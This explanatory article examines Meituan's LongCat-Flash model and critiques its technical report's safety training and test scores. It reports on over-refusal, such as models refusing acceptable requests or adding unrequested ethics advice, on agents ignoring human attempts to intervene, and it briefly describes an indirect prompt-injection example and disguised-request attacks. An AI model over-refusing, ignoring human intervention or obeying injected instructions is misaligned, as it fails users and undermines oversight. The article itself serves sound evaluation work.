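# Meituan's LongCat-Flash Technical Report and Its Safety Section

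## The company, the model and the technical report

LongCat-Flash is a large language model from Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. Meituan released the conversational version, LongCat-Flash-Chat, on 1 September 2025, along with the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), a 36-page account of the model's design, training and test results. Most of the report is about capability, speed and cost. Its safety material, a few paragraphs and four rows of a table, covers which requests the model should refuse and how it did on Meituan's own test queries.

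### Meituan and Light Year

Wang Xing founded Meituan in Beijing in 2010. It started by selling group-discount vouchers and grew into a platform for local services, including takeaway meals, restaurant reviews, hotel bookings and groceries. In 2024 it had more than 770 million paying users.

Meituan's most visible early move into language models was buying the AI start-up Light Year. *Meituan acquires AI startup Light Year* (Cheng, 2023) reports that Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen set up the company in February 2023. He said at the time that he had invested US$50 million, according to *China’s Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s AI Startup for USD285 Million* (Lu and Lv, 2023). By the end of June, Meituan had agreed to buy the whole company.

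Under the terms in Meituan's stock exchange filing, *Connected Transactions in Relation to the Acquisition of the Entire Interest* (2023), Meituan would pay about US$233.7 million in cash for Light Year, take on RMB366.9 million of debt (roughly another US$50 million) and give Wang Huiwen one yuan. The two sides set the price with reference to Light Year's net cash of about US$285 million, so Meituan got the people and the technology for very little beyond the value of that cash. Two of the investors received exactly what they had put in, US$28 million for the venture fund HongShan and US$5 million for a holding company of Wang Xing's. Wang Xing abstained from the board vote. Light Year had about 70 employees, according to TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen’s AI Venture Light Year* (2023).

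There is little evidence that LongCat grew out of Light Year. According to *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the LongCat team, under Cai Xunliang, builds Meituan's base models. A separate team, GN06, descended from Light Year and an earlier AI group, makes products such as a web browser and companionship apps. This is how the teams were organised in late 2026, and people may well have moved between them before then. Caixin Global's *Meituan enters open source AI race with LongCat model* (2025) includes an apparently AI-generated timeline, according to which Meituan was already using LongCat internally by early 2025 for coding, meetings and documents.

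Yicai Global's *Meituan Founder Vows AI Offensive After China’s Delivery Price War* reports that Meituan's research and development costs rose 24 percent to CNY26 billion in 2025, and attributes the increase to AI. Wang Xing told investors that the company would not rush to become one of the "token factories", firms that sell raw model output. He wanted AI to improve Meituan's own local services.

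### How the model works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts. LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters and is open-weight, so anyone can download them and run the model. Meituan released them under the permissive MIT licence, according to its model card, *LongCat-Flash-Chat*. The first and longest stage of training teaches a model to predict text in general. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. LongCat-Flash-Chat is a "non-thinking" model, which means that it answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning.

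Using all 560 billion parameters for every token would take a great deal of computation, so LongCat-Flash uses a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts. A component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores process it.

The main design idea in LongCat-Flash is to add experts that do nothing. A zero-computation expert returns its input unchanged. Each of the model's 28 layers has 512 ordinary experts and 256 zero-computation experts, and the router picks exactly 12 of these 768 for each token. A hard token can get 12 ordinary experts, while an easy one may get only a few, with zero-computation experts filling the remaining places at almost no cost. In slightly simplified notation, the team's formula for a layer's output is:

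MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₇₆₈E₇₆₈(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the experts, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The first 512 experts are small neural networks, and the other 256 return x unchanged. The weight gᵢ equals the router's score R(x)ᵢ if expert i is among the 12 with the highest R(x)ᵢ + bᵢ, and zero otherwise. The bias bᵢ affects which experts the router picks but not the weights of their outputs.

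The bias is needed because the model otherwise tends to underuse the zero-computation experts, and the saving in computation disappears. During training, a controller raises the bias of any ordinary expert that gets less than its target share of tokens and lowers the bias of any that gets more. The target is one token in 64 for each ordinary expert, so when all 512 meet it, the average token uses 8 ordinary experts and 4 zero-computation ones. The average settled to within 1 percent of 8 after about 20 billion tokens of training. The standard deviation grew to about 3, so different tokens get quite different amounts of computation.

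Meituan's published figure is that each token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, and about 27 billion on average. A little arithmetic reproduces this. The token's representation is 6,144 numbers wide and an ordinary expert is 2,048 wide inside. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, it has about 3 × 6144 × 2048 = 37.7 million parameters. One ordinary expert in each of the 28 layers therefore comes to about 1.06 billion. Take 18.6 billion as the cost of a token that uses no ordinary expert anywhere:

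- With 8 ordinary experts per layer, the total is 18.6 + 8.5, or about 27 billion.
- With 12 per layer, it is 18.6 + 12.7, or about 31.3 billion.

The full model's total is also consistent, since 512 experts per layer come to about 541 billion parameters, and adding 18.6 billion gives 560 billion. The published range therefore shows the limits of the design, but not how widely real tokens spread between them.

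To test whether variable allocation helps, the LongCat team compared two smaller models with the same average computation. One always used 8 experts, for 6 billion active parameters per token. The other picked 12 from a mixed pool, and its active parameters varied between 4.2 and 7.0 billion. The second model made consistently smaller prediction errors. The team also examined how the full-sized model distributes computation. In the first layer, punctuation, numbers and function words such as articles and prepositions get less computation. English text gets more than Chinese or mathematical text.

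A second design feature reduces delay. The experts sit on different chips, so each layer has to send tokens out and collect the results, and chips can sit idle in the meantime. LongCat-Flash has a shortcut connection that sends tokens to the experts earlier, so another part of the layer can compute while the tokens travel. This cut the share of training time lost to waiting from 25.3 to 8.4 percent, and it barely changed prediction quality in smaller test models.

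The team reports output of over 100 tokens per second at a cost of US$0.70 per million tokens. It calculated the cost by assuming a price of US$2 an hour for each graphics processor.

### Training

The team first trained a 14-layer version of the model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of it to make the full model's 28 layers. In the team's smaller experiments, models that began this way got worse for a while, then learned faster and ended up ahead of models that started from random weights.

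General training then covered about 20 trillion tokens. The team says the whole run, of more than 20 trillion tokens, took under 30 days, or nearly 8 million tokens a second. In the later part of general training, science, mathematics and code made up 70 percent of the text. A further stage concentrated on reasoning and coding, and much of its material was machine-generated. The team then extended the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000. To keep test questions out of the training data, the team removed any web page or code file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a known test set.

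Post-training had three parts. For reasoning and coding, the team generated new mathematics problems, had several models answer each one, and kept the most consistent answer. It also collected thousands of successful attempts at repairing real software.

To train the model to use tools, Meituan built a simulated environment with 80,000 mock tools across 1,600 imagined applications. Some of the simulated users were reluctant to give information, so the model had to learn to ask few but good questions. Judging by the space it gets in the report, the team cared about this part most. It fits Wang Xing's stated aim, since an assistant that books a table or a hotel room has to use many tools and deal with a customer who hasn't said everything.

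The third part, general ability, covered instruction following, long documents and safety. It covered safety through a content safety policy that assigns a type of response to each kind of query.

### How well it performed

The team compared LongCat-Flash with six other chat models of mid-2025, all in non-thinking mode: DeepSeek-V3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A selection of the results, with higher scores better throughout:

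| Benchmark | What it tests | LongCat-Flash | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 89.65 | 88.91 (Kimi K2) |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | Customer service with tools | 73.68 | 67.50 (Kimi K2) |
| VitaBench | Tasks from Meituan's own lines of business | 24.30 | 23.00 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| ArenaHard-V2 | Head-to-head quality of answers | 86.50 | 88.20 (Qwen3) |
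| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 39.51 | 40.74 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 61.25 | 68.33 (Qwen3) |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 60.40 | 68.00 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.23 | 80.30 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| GraphWalks-128k | Tracing links through very long text | 51.05 | 85.02 (GPT-4.1) |

The model was strongest at following instructions and using tools. It was middling on science and on repairing software, and poor at GraphWalks, a long-text test on which only Kimi K2 did worse. The LongCat team concedes the model's weaker results on science and long texts. On CMMLU, a test of general knowledge in Chinese, the model came fifth of seven, behind Claude.

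The VitaBench lead deserves the least weight, because Meituan wrote that benchmark and had not yet published it, the margin is 1.3 points, and every model failed most of the tasks. Some of the rivals' figures, including the Claude score on SWE-Bench-Verified, also come from public reports rather than the team's own runs. Still, it seems fair to call the model competitive among non-thinking models as of September 2025, since a company inflating its results would be unlikely to publish that GraphWalks score. The comparison is now dated, as Meituan released LongCat-2.5 on 2 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026).

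### The document and its two versions

The technical report describes the model's architecture, general training and post-training, followed by the computing systems for training and for running the finished model. It ends with a short conclusion, a list of contributors, the references and an appendix on the router.

Safety has no heading in the table of contents, and the word doesn't appear in the abstract, the introduction or the conclusion. The account of safety training is one paragraph of fewer than 150 words, the last item under "General Capability", while the account of the systems for running the model takes about five pages. The evaluation section adds a list of four risk categories, a sentence on how the team prepared its private test queries, and a one-sentence verdict. Four of the 30 rows of scores for the chat model are for safety.

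Meituan posted the report on 1 September 2025 and a second version on 19 September. The model card still shows the first version's scores. The second version raised nine of them and lowered two, across five tests, all for rival models. Qwen3 gained the most, rising from 36 to 48 on the airline part of τ²-Bench, a test of tool use. Kimi K2 fell from 82.20 to 71.70 on AceBench, another tool-use test, and that correction helped move LongCat-Flash from fourth place to joint second.

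The second version also adds safety, misspelled as "safty tasks", to the sentence listing what the team evaluated. The first version's table already included the four rows of safety scores. Those scores and the paragraphs on safety are identical in both versions.

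## How the model was taught to answer or refuse unsafe requests

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash to handle unsafe requests by giving it example answers to imitate. The company collected queries, decided what type of answer each should get, and produced answers of that type. The basic scheme comes from OpenAI, although Meituan describes using only part of it.

### From query to training example

Meituan based this training on a content safety policy that sorts queries into more than 40 safety categories. Each query then gets one of five response types: comply, comply with a guideline, soft refuse, soft refuse with a guideline, or hard refuse. Meituan says it has explicit criteria for each type, but the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* doesn't include them or any example of a query or an answer.

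The queries came from four sources:

- **Open-domain text**, meaning text on any subject.
- **Internal business risk reports.** These presumably record problems on Meituan's own platform, where fraud, harassment and leaked addresses are obvious possibilities.
- **Government Q&A.** This could mean questions that citizens put to public bodies, with the official answers, or questions about the government.
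- **Red-team queries**, which language models wrote to provoke unsafe answers.

Mixing sources like this makes sense because a model whose safety training contains only attacks can learn to refuse anything that resembles one. Ordinary text supplies harmless questions on the same subjects.

An automated system labelled each query with a safety category, and people checked the labels. The policy then determined the response type, and the system generated an answer of that type. People evaluated these answers before Meituan used them as training targets, the text that the model should learn to produce for each query.

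All the safety work Meituan describes happened in post-training. Meituan filtered out badly written or incomplete text during general training, but doesn't mention filtering out dangerous content. Post-training also taught the model to decline to answer when a long document lacks the information needed, but this was meant to stop it from making things up.

### The OpenAI scheme

Developers often train chat models on human feedback. Annotators compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this goes wrong when the annotators' instructions are vague. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave users who mentioned self-harm a US suicide hotline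 number, which was no use to anyone outside the country.

The OpenAI team's solution was to write the rules out in detail. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category a response type. The team's example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with nine categories and three response types:

- **Hard refusal:** a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
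- **Soft refusal:** a more careful answer that still declines. To someone asking about methods of self-harm, the model should respond with sympathy and encourage them to seek help.
- **Comply:** a full and helpful answer.

Some of the categories exist to prevent over-refusal. A request to summarise a historical event involving hate speech, for example, falls under "comply".

The team then broke the desired behaviour into simple true-or-false statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer judges the user". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. These estimates go straight into the reward for reinforcement learning:

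R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the user's prompt and c is the model's answer. R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a number based on the grader's estimates, and the weight wᵢ sets how much it counts. There are 18 to 23 of these numbers, depending on the response type.

To find the weights, the team generated four answers of known quality for each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The weights minimise the average of the following quantity over pairs of answers:

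max(0, 1 + R_tot(p, worse answer) − R_tot(p, better answer))

A pair adds nothing to this average once the better answer leads by at least one point. The calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights to fit.

The team compared three models, and people who knew the policy well judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two percentages, so a model needs to do well on both to get a high F1.

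| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human feedback on safety | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards did better than human feedback because they caused far fewer needless refusals, but they didn't make the model safer than human feedback did. The F1 scores understate the value of safety training, since the model without any came second. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, an automated check found that this model avoided unsafe content only 69 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the model with rule-based rewards.

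### What Meituan changed

Meituan's policy has more than four times as many categories as OpenAI's example, but the two aren't directly comparable because Mu and colleagues deliberately left out many harms that a commercial policy would need to cover.

Meituan doesn't explain the two new "with guideline" types. The most likely meaning is that some categories come with instructions about what an answer must contain, such as advice to see a doctor in answers about medicines. A guideline could instead be an approved position that the answer has to follow.

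The biggest difference is that OpenAI used the rules again as rewards during reinforcement learning, after training on ideal answers much as Meituan did. Meituan describes only training on examples. An example shows one good answer to one query, and the model has to learn which features of that answer matter. A rule-based reward can penalise a specific fault whenever it appears.

One of OpenAI's experiments gives some idea of the effect this could have. After training on ideal answers alone, a mid-sized model refused in exactly the right style on 56 percent of the requests that called for a hard refusal. After further reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward and no rules, that figure fell to zero. When the rules were included, it rose to 77 percent. The difference in F1 was much smaller, 92.3 without the rules and 94.1 with them. Examples alone therefore taught the model fairly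 well when to refuse, but it lost the correct refusal style in further training without the rules.

This may not apply to LongCat-Flash, because OpenAI's helpfulness reward also covered the unsafe prompts and so worked directly against the examples. Meituan may have done nothing similar. In describing training for tool use, Meituan mentions "cold start" data and "exploration", terms that usually refer to reinforcement learning, but in describing safety it mentions only training targets. It's unclear whether any reinforcement learning covered safety, or whether reinforcement learning for other skills came after the safety examples.

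The balance of the data also matters. When the OpenAI team first turned its policy into human comparisons for a reward model, the resulting chat model refused every acceptable request in the test set. Only a third of the acceptable requests in the training data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing them was wrong. The safety data had this effect even though it made up just 1 percent of the reward model's training data. Soft refusals also came out badly until the team raised the number of prompts calling for them from about a quarter of the number of "comply" prompts to roughly the same number.

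### An invented example

Since Meituan gives no examples, the one below is made up, including the category names.

Suppose a user writes that they have lost their job, haven't slept properly for weeks and can't see the point of anything any more, and asks what to do. The automated system labels the message "emotional distress", and a person confirms the label. The policy assigns "comply with guideline" to this category. The guideline might require the answer to acknowledge how the user feels, suggest talking to a friend or a doctor, and avoid a diagnosis.

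The system then drafts an answer with practical advice about sleep and looking for work. A reviewer might reject a draft that opens with CV tips and accept one that begins with the user's state of mind. The accepted answer becomes the training target for that message.

A different label would have changed the answer. If the request had been labelled "employment advice", the response type might have been plain "comply", making the CV tips acceptable. A "self-harm" label might have led to "soft refuse", and the model could have learned to withhold ordinary advice about sleep from people who need it.

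Automated labels are sometimes wrong. In OpenAI's experiments, human labellers agreed with 96 percent of the automated labels for soft refusal, 90 percent of those for hard refusal and 85 percent of those for "comply". Those experiments had only three options, while Meituan's system has to choose between more than 40 categories, so the human check matters a good deal.

### What Meituan left out

The report doesn't say what share of the labels and answers human reviewers checked, or how often the reviewers disagreed with the automated system. It also doesn't list the categories, so readers can't tell which subjects the policy covers or which lead to a hard refusal.

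Meituan also doesn't give the number of safety examples or how they were split between response types. Without that split, it's hard to predict whether the model leans towards refusing too much or too little. OpenAI's team published these figures for its own experiments, along with its code.

The report also includes no test of the pipeline itself, so readers can't tell how much of the model's safety behaviour comes from it or whether the two extra response types helped. Meituan could have trained a smaller model with and without the safety examples, or with three response types instead of five, as it did when it tested its zero-computation experts.

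### China's rules for public AI services

Meituan says the policy follows its "internal content guidelines" and that answers comply with "safety standards", but it doesn't name the standards. The obvious candidates are China's rules for AI services.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Companies whose staff label training data must write clear labelling rules, train the staff and spot-check their work. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

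The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and don't apply to a company that only develops a model. But the technical report links to a LongCat chat site, which is covered if it serves people in mainland China.

The details are in a document known as TC260-003, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups:

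- Eight concern violations of core socialist values, including most of the content that the Interim Measures prohibit.
- Nine are forms of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

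The document also limits refusals. A service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. For testing, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it shouldn't. In samples of at least 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and at most 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model can't pass by declining to discuss Chinese politics.

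A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), has since built on this document. It keeps the 31 risks and the refusal thresholds, and suggests fine-tuning on safety-labelled data as one way to make a model safer. It came into force on 1 November 2025, two months after LongCat-Flash was released, but had been public since the end of June.

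Meituan's pipeline would fit TC260's labelling requirements well. TC260 asks for labelling rules that cover all 31 risks and for at least one person to review every safety label, and Meituan describes a detailed policy and human checks. Official answers from government Q&A would be useful for political questions that the model isn't allowed to refuse. If a "guideline" is an approved position, "comply with guideline" would be a natural response type for these questions.

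This evidence is circumstantial. Meituan names none of the three documents in its account of its safety work, and it doesn't mention politics in the four risk categories it tests. The requirements also call for companies to filter illegal content out of all their training data, but Meituan doesn't describe doing this. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both sets of requirements, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow such standards as they rush to release new models. Still, a large Chinese company with a public chatbot would have had good reason to write its content guidelines with these rules in mind, so some of the 40-odd categories are probably political.

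## How safety was tested and what the scores show

Meituan tested the finished model's safety on its own private queries, in four categories:

- **Harmful:** violence, hate speech, insults, harassment and bullying, self-harm and suicide, and adult content.
- **Criminal:** illegal activities, "underage violations", and terrorism and extreme violence.
- **Misinformation:** misinformation and disinformation, "unsafe practices", and hallucination, meaning facts that the model makes up.
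- **Privacy:** violations of privacy and "infringement".

Every list in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* ends with "etc.", so the lists give examples, not full definitions. The categories also overlap, with violence appearing under both Harmful and Criminal, and it isn't obvious why unsafe practices count as misinformation. Meituan doesn't explain how the four categories relate to the 40-odd in its content safety policy.

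The team wrote what it calls "a sufficient number" of queries for each category. People then checked that each query was of good quality and in the right category. Meituan doesn't describe any human review of the answers.

Private queries have an advantage, since a model can't have memorised a test that nobody has published, but nobody outside Meituan can repeat the test. Meituan's own model could also still have an advantage if the test queries came from the same sources as the safety training examples, and Meituan doesn't say whether it kept the two apart.

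Meituan compared LongCat-Flash with the same six models as in the capability tests, again in non-thinking mode, and used the official APIs for the closed ones. Switching off thinking probably made little difference to the safety scores. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of work by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI on models from 15 developers, reasoning models were far more capable than others in 2025 but about equally safe.

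### The scores

Higher scores are better. The last row is a simple average of the four scores above it, which Meituan doesn't give.

| Category | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83.98 | 82.79 | 80.82 | 66.56 | 56.19 | 53.91 | – |
| Criminal | 91.24 | 87.83 | 89.13 | 87.58 | 81.58 | 77.19 | – |
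| Misinformation | 81.72 | 83.17 | 77.76 | 54.91 | 45.49 | 42.68 | – |
| Privacy | 93.98 | 98.80 | 98.80 | 100.00 | 98.80 | 96.39 | – |
| Average | 87.73 | 88.15 | 86.63 | 77.26 | 70.52 | 67.54 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has no safety scores, and Meituan gives no reason.

Meituan comments on the scores in only one sentence, where it calls the model's overall ability to spot and reduce risks "outstanding" and singles out Harmful and Criminal as its best categories. The report's general conclusion is about efficiency, stable training and agentic skills, not safety.

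The report's claim about Harmful and Criminal is accurate, since LongCat-Flash came first on both. It came second on Misinformation and last on Privacy, and its average is slightly below DeepSeek's. That average weights the categories equally. If Privacy counted for less than about two-thirds as much as each of the others, LongCat-Flash would come first. So it's reasonable to say that LongCat-Flash was among the best three on Meituan's test. "Outstanding" is generous, because the model fell 16 points short of a perfect score on Harmful and 18 points short on Misinformation.

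LongCat-Flash's leads are also small, at 1.19 points over DeepSeek on Harmful and 2.11 over Qwen3 on Criminal. If each score is the percentage of answers that passed, a standard significance test on independent samples would need about 7,500 queries per model to confirm the Harmful lead and about 1,500 to confirm the Criminal one. Every model presumably answered the same queries, so a paired test might need fewer, but it would require per-query results, which Meituan hasn't published. The gaps between the top three and GPT-4.1 or Kimi K2 on Harmful and Misinformation are far too large to be due to chance, unless the sets were tiny.

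### How many queries were there?

Meituan doesn't give the number of queries, but the Privacy scores offer a clue. All of them fit whole numbers out of 83:

- 78 out of 83 is 93.98 percent (LongCat-Flash).
- 80 out of 83 is 96.39 percent (Kimi K2).
- 82 out of 83 is 98.80 percent (DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1).
- 83 out of 83 is 100 percent (Claude).

The only query totals below 665 that fit every score are multiples of 83, so the Privacy set probably had 83 queries or a multiple of that. This inference assumes that every answer either passed or failed and that every query counted equally.

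With 83 queries, LongCat-Flash failed five and Claude failed none. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.06). For the gap between LongCat-Flash and each of the three models that failed one query, the figure is about 21 percent. Neither result meets the usual 5 percent threshold, so LongCat-Flash's last place on Privacy may be due to chance. But this depends heavily on the size of the set. With 166 separate queries, the same percentages would mean ten failures against none, and p would fall to about 0.002.

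The Criminal set must have been larger, or Meituan scored it in a more complicated way, because no total below 200 fits all six scores.

### What nobody outside Meituan can judge

Meituan explains how it calculated the scores for each group of capability tests, but not for safety. A safety score of 83.98 is probably the percentage of acceptable answers, but "acceptable" could mean that the answer contained nothing dangerous, that the model refused, or that the answer matched the response type in Meituan's policy. A polite answer that corrects a false claim could pass under the first definition but fail under the second.

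Meituan also doesn't say whether people or a language model graded the answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist for reporting safety tests that asks for this, along with the name of any grading model, the size of the test set, and the date. Meituan gives none of these. The checklist came out almost a year after LongCat-Flash, so Meituan couldn't have followed it, but readers need those facts to interpret the scores.

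The choice of grader can change the results considerably. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated judges on Chinese questions and answers, using labels that several models produced and three experts checked in samples. On questions with disguised wording, no judge was best at both catching unsafe answers and leaving safe ones alone. All seven missed more unsafe answers when the question used an acrostic to hide its meaning. Even a fairly good judge makes enough mistakes to affect a lead of one or two points, unless the mistakes affect every model equally.

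The language of the queries is also unknown, though Chinese seems likely given the company and its sources of training queries. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, describe how people disguise Chinese requests by spelling words in the Latin alphabet, splitting characters into their parts or using underground slang. They argue that models with mostly English safety training often miss these tricks. If Meituan's queries used them, Claude and GPT-4.1 would have been at a disadvantage, but this wouldn't explain why Kimi K2 did even worse.

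### Why three rivals scored so low

GPT-4.1 scored 45.49 on Misinformation and Claude 54.91, while the top three all scored above 77. The gap may be because Meituan marked the answers by its own policy. If the queries included Chinese politics and the policy treated departures from the official position as misinformation, an accurate answer could fail.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) provides some evidence that the models differ on such subjects. DeepSeek refused 30.9 percent of queries on sensitive Chinese topics, such as censorship and the persecution of Uyghurs, while GPT-4.1 refused 4.9 percent. That 26-point difference is smaller than the 38-point gap between the two models in Meituan's test, so a similar difference in refusals wouldn't account for the whole gap, even if every Misinformation query had been about such topics and every refusal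 had counted as a pass. Answers that repeated the official position could account for the rest.

Kimi K2 doesn't fit this explanation. Its developer, Moonshot, is also Chinese and has to follow the same rules, yet Kimi K2 had the lowest Misinformation score, 42.68, so Chinese origin alone doesn't produce a high score.

A possible answer is that some companies filter political content outside the model. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 accurate claims critical of China, using four prompts for each claim. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before its newer model, Kimi K3, could answer. Running a Moonshot model from downloaded weights bypasses this kind of filter. Meituan doesn't say how it ran the open-weight models, so it may have tested Kimi K2 without one.

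Political grading also doesn't explain the rest of the table very well. Claude, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 also finished fourth, fifth and sixth, in the same order, on Harmful and Criminal. Those categories include insults, self-harm and terrorism, where the official position on Chinese politics should rarely matter. A common cause seems more plausible. Meituan may have wanted a particular style of answer, such as a refusal with advice, or those three models may be more likely to answer risky questions.

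The number of failures suggests that Meituan's test was unusually hard or its marking unusually strict. Yang and colleagues also built their test from an internal Chinese safety policy, and Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other Chinese models gave unsafe answers to at most 3.35 percent of its plainly worded questions. In Meituan's test, the older Kimi K2 fell 46 points short of full marks in the Harmful category, and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell 17 short. The newer models may be safer, but they would have to be enormously safer for that alone to explain the difference.

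LongCat-Flash would have had an advantage if Meituan used the same policy to train it and to score the answers. That advantage can't fully explain its scores, because DeepSeek and Qwen3 did almost as well without Meituan's training. Still, the scores are better evidence of how closely a model's answers match Meituan's standards than of how safe the model would be elsewhere.

Other tests of misinformation can produce a very different ranking. Quelle and colleagues gave 17 models claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda and asked for social media posts based on them. Three newer Claude models repeated or strengthened the claims in 9 to 13 percent of their answers, compared with 62 to 67 percent for two newer DeepSeek models. In Meituan's test, DeepSeek scored 28 points higher than Claude. The models, the language and the task may all have been different, so neither result disproves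 the other, but Meituan's Misinformation scores don't establish a general ranking.

### Missing tests

The technical report includes no test of over-refusal, so a model that refused almost everything might have scored very well. The omission is strange because Meituan's policy includes a "comply" response and the Chinese standards for public AI services limit refusals. Zaghouani and colleagues include prompts in their dataset that sound dangerous but deserve an ordinary answer, partly because excessive caution can discourage vulnerable people from looking for help. Quelle and colleagues found that the model most resistant to propaganda, Claude Haiku 4.5, complied with only 70 percent of their requests involving harmless political facts. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics.

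Meituan also doesn't report how the model handles adversarial prompts, in which a user disguises a request or tries to persuade the model to break its rules. It used red-team queries in training but doesn't say whether the test included any. Such prompts could change the scores considerably. When Yang and colleagues disguised their 538 questions using 21 methods, producing 8,877 new ones, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1–3 percent to 12–30 percent, depending on the model. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried five methods of attack on 22 models in *ForesightSafety Bench*, and the safety ranking changed substantially. Llama models that had seemed safe under direct questions became several times more likely to give harmful answers, while Claude models held up well.

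The tests also didn't measure dangerous capability, meaning whether the model could give someone serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The four categories might include a few questions about weapons, but refusing them doesn't show what the model can do. Other developers' models often didn't even refuse. On one set of harmful biology questions in Concordia AI's monitoring, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the questions, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent.

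Meituan also reports no safety tests of the model while it uses tools. An agent with tools can take harmful actions as well as give bad advice, and it can encounter instructions written by strangers. For example, a restaurant listing could contain hidden instructions for a booking assistant to send the customer's address to someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection, and none of Meituan's four categories clearly covers it.

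A model's safety in conversation is a poor guide to its safety as an agent. Tong and colleagues found that nearly all models did well on ordinary content safety but much worse when acting as agents, where some ignored human attempts to intervene. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 12 models as agents over several turns. Five behaved unsafely in around half of the tests, and three did so in more than 70 percent. One of those three was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with no safety scores in Meituan's table.

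No independent safety or censorship test of LongCat-Flash appears to exist, at least in English. Quelle and colleagues tested four Chinese models, and Yang and colleagues tested another four, but none came from Meituan.

### Should Meituan have done more?

Meituan's safety section was fairly ordinary for mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, covered seven leading developers in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial tests for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The two Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek and Zhipu, both got an F overall. The institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also records a 22-page technical report from one developer with no safety evaluations.

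A technical report mainly describes how a team built a model. Meituan could have left out the safety comparison but published it, including a row where its own model came last. In the model card, Meituan also advises developers to assess the model's safety themselves before using it in sensitive situations.

But the better developers were already doing far more. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published a 29-page alignment assessment and a separate 25-page report on safeguards. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, covers 88 chat safety tasks with 16,458 marked answers per model, and names the model that marked them. It also covers 311 tasks for agents, including malicious requests, prompt injection and harmless work. This shows that a developer of open models can report such tests in detail, although the report came more than a year after LongCat-Flash.

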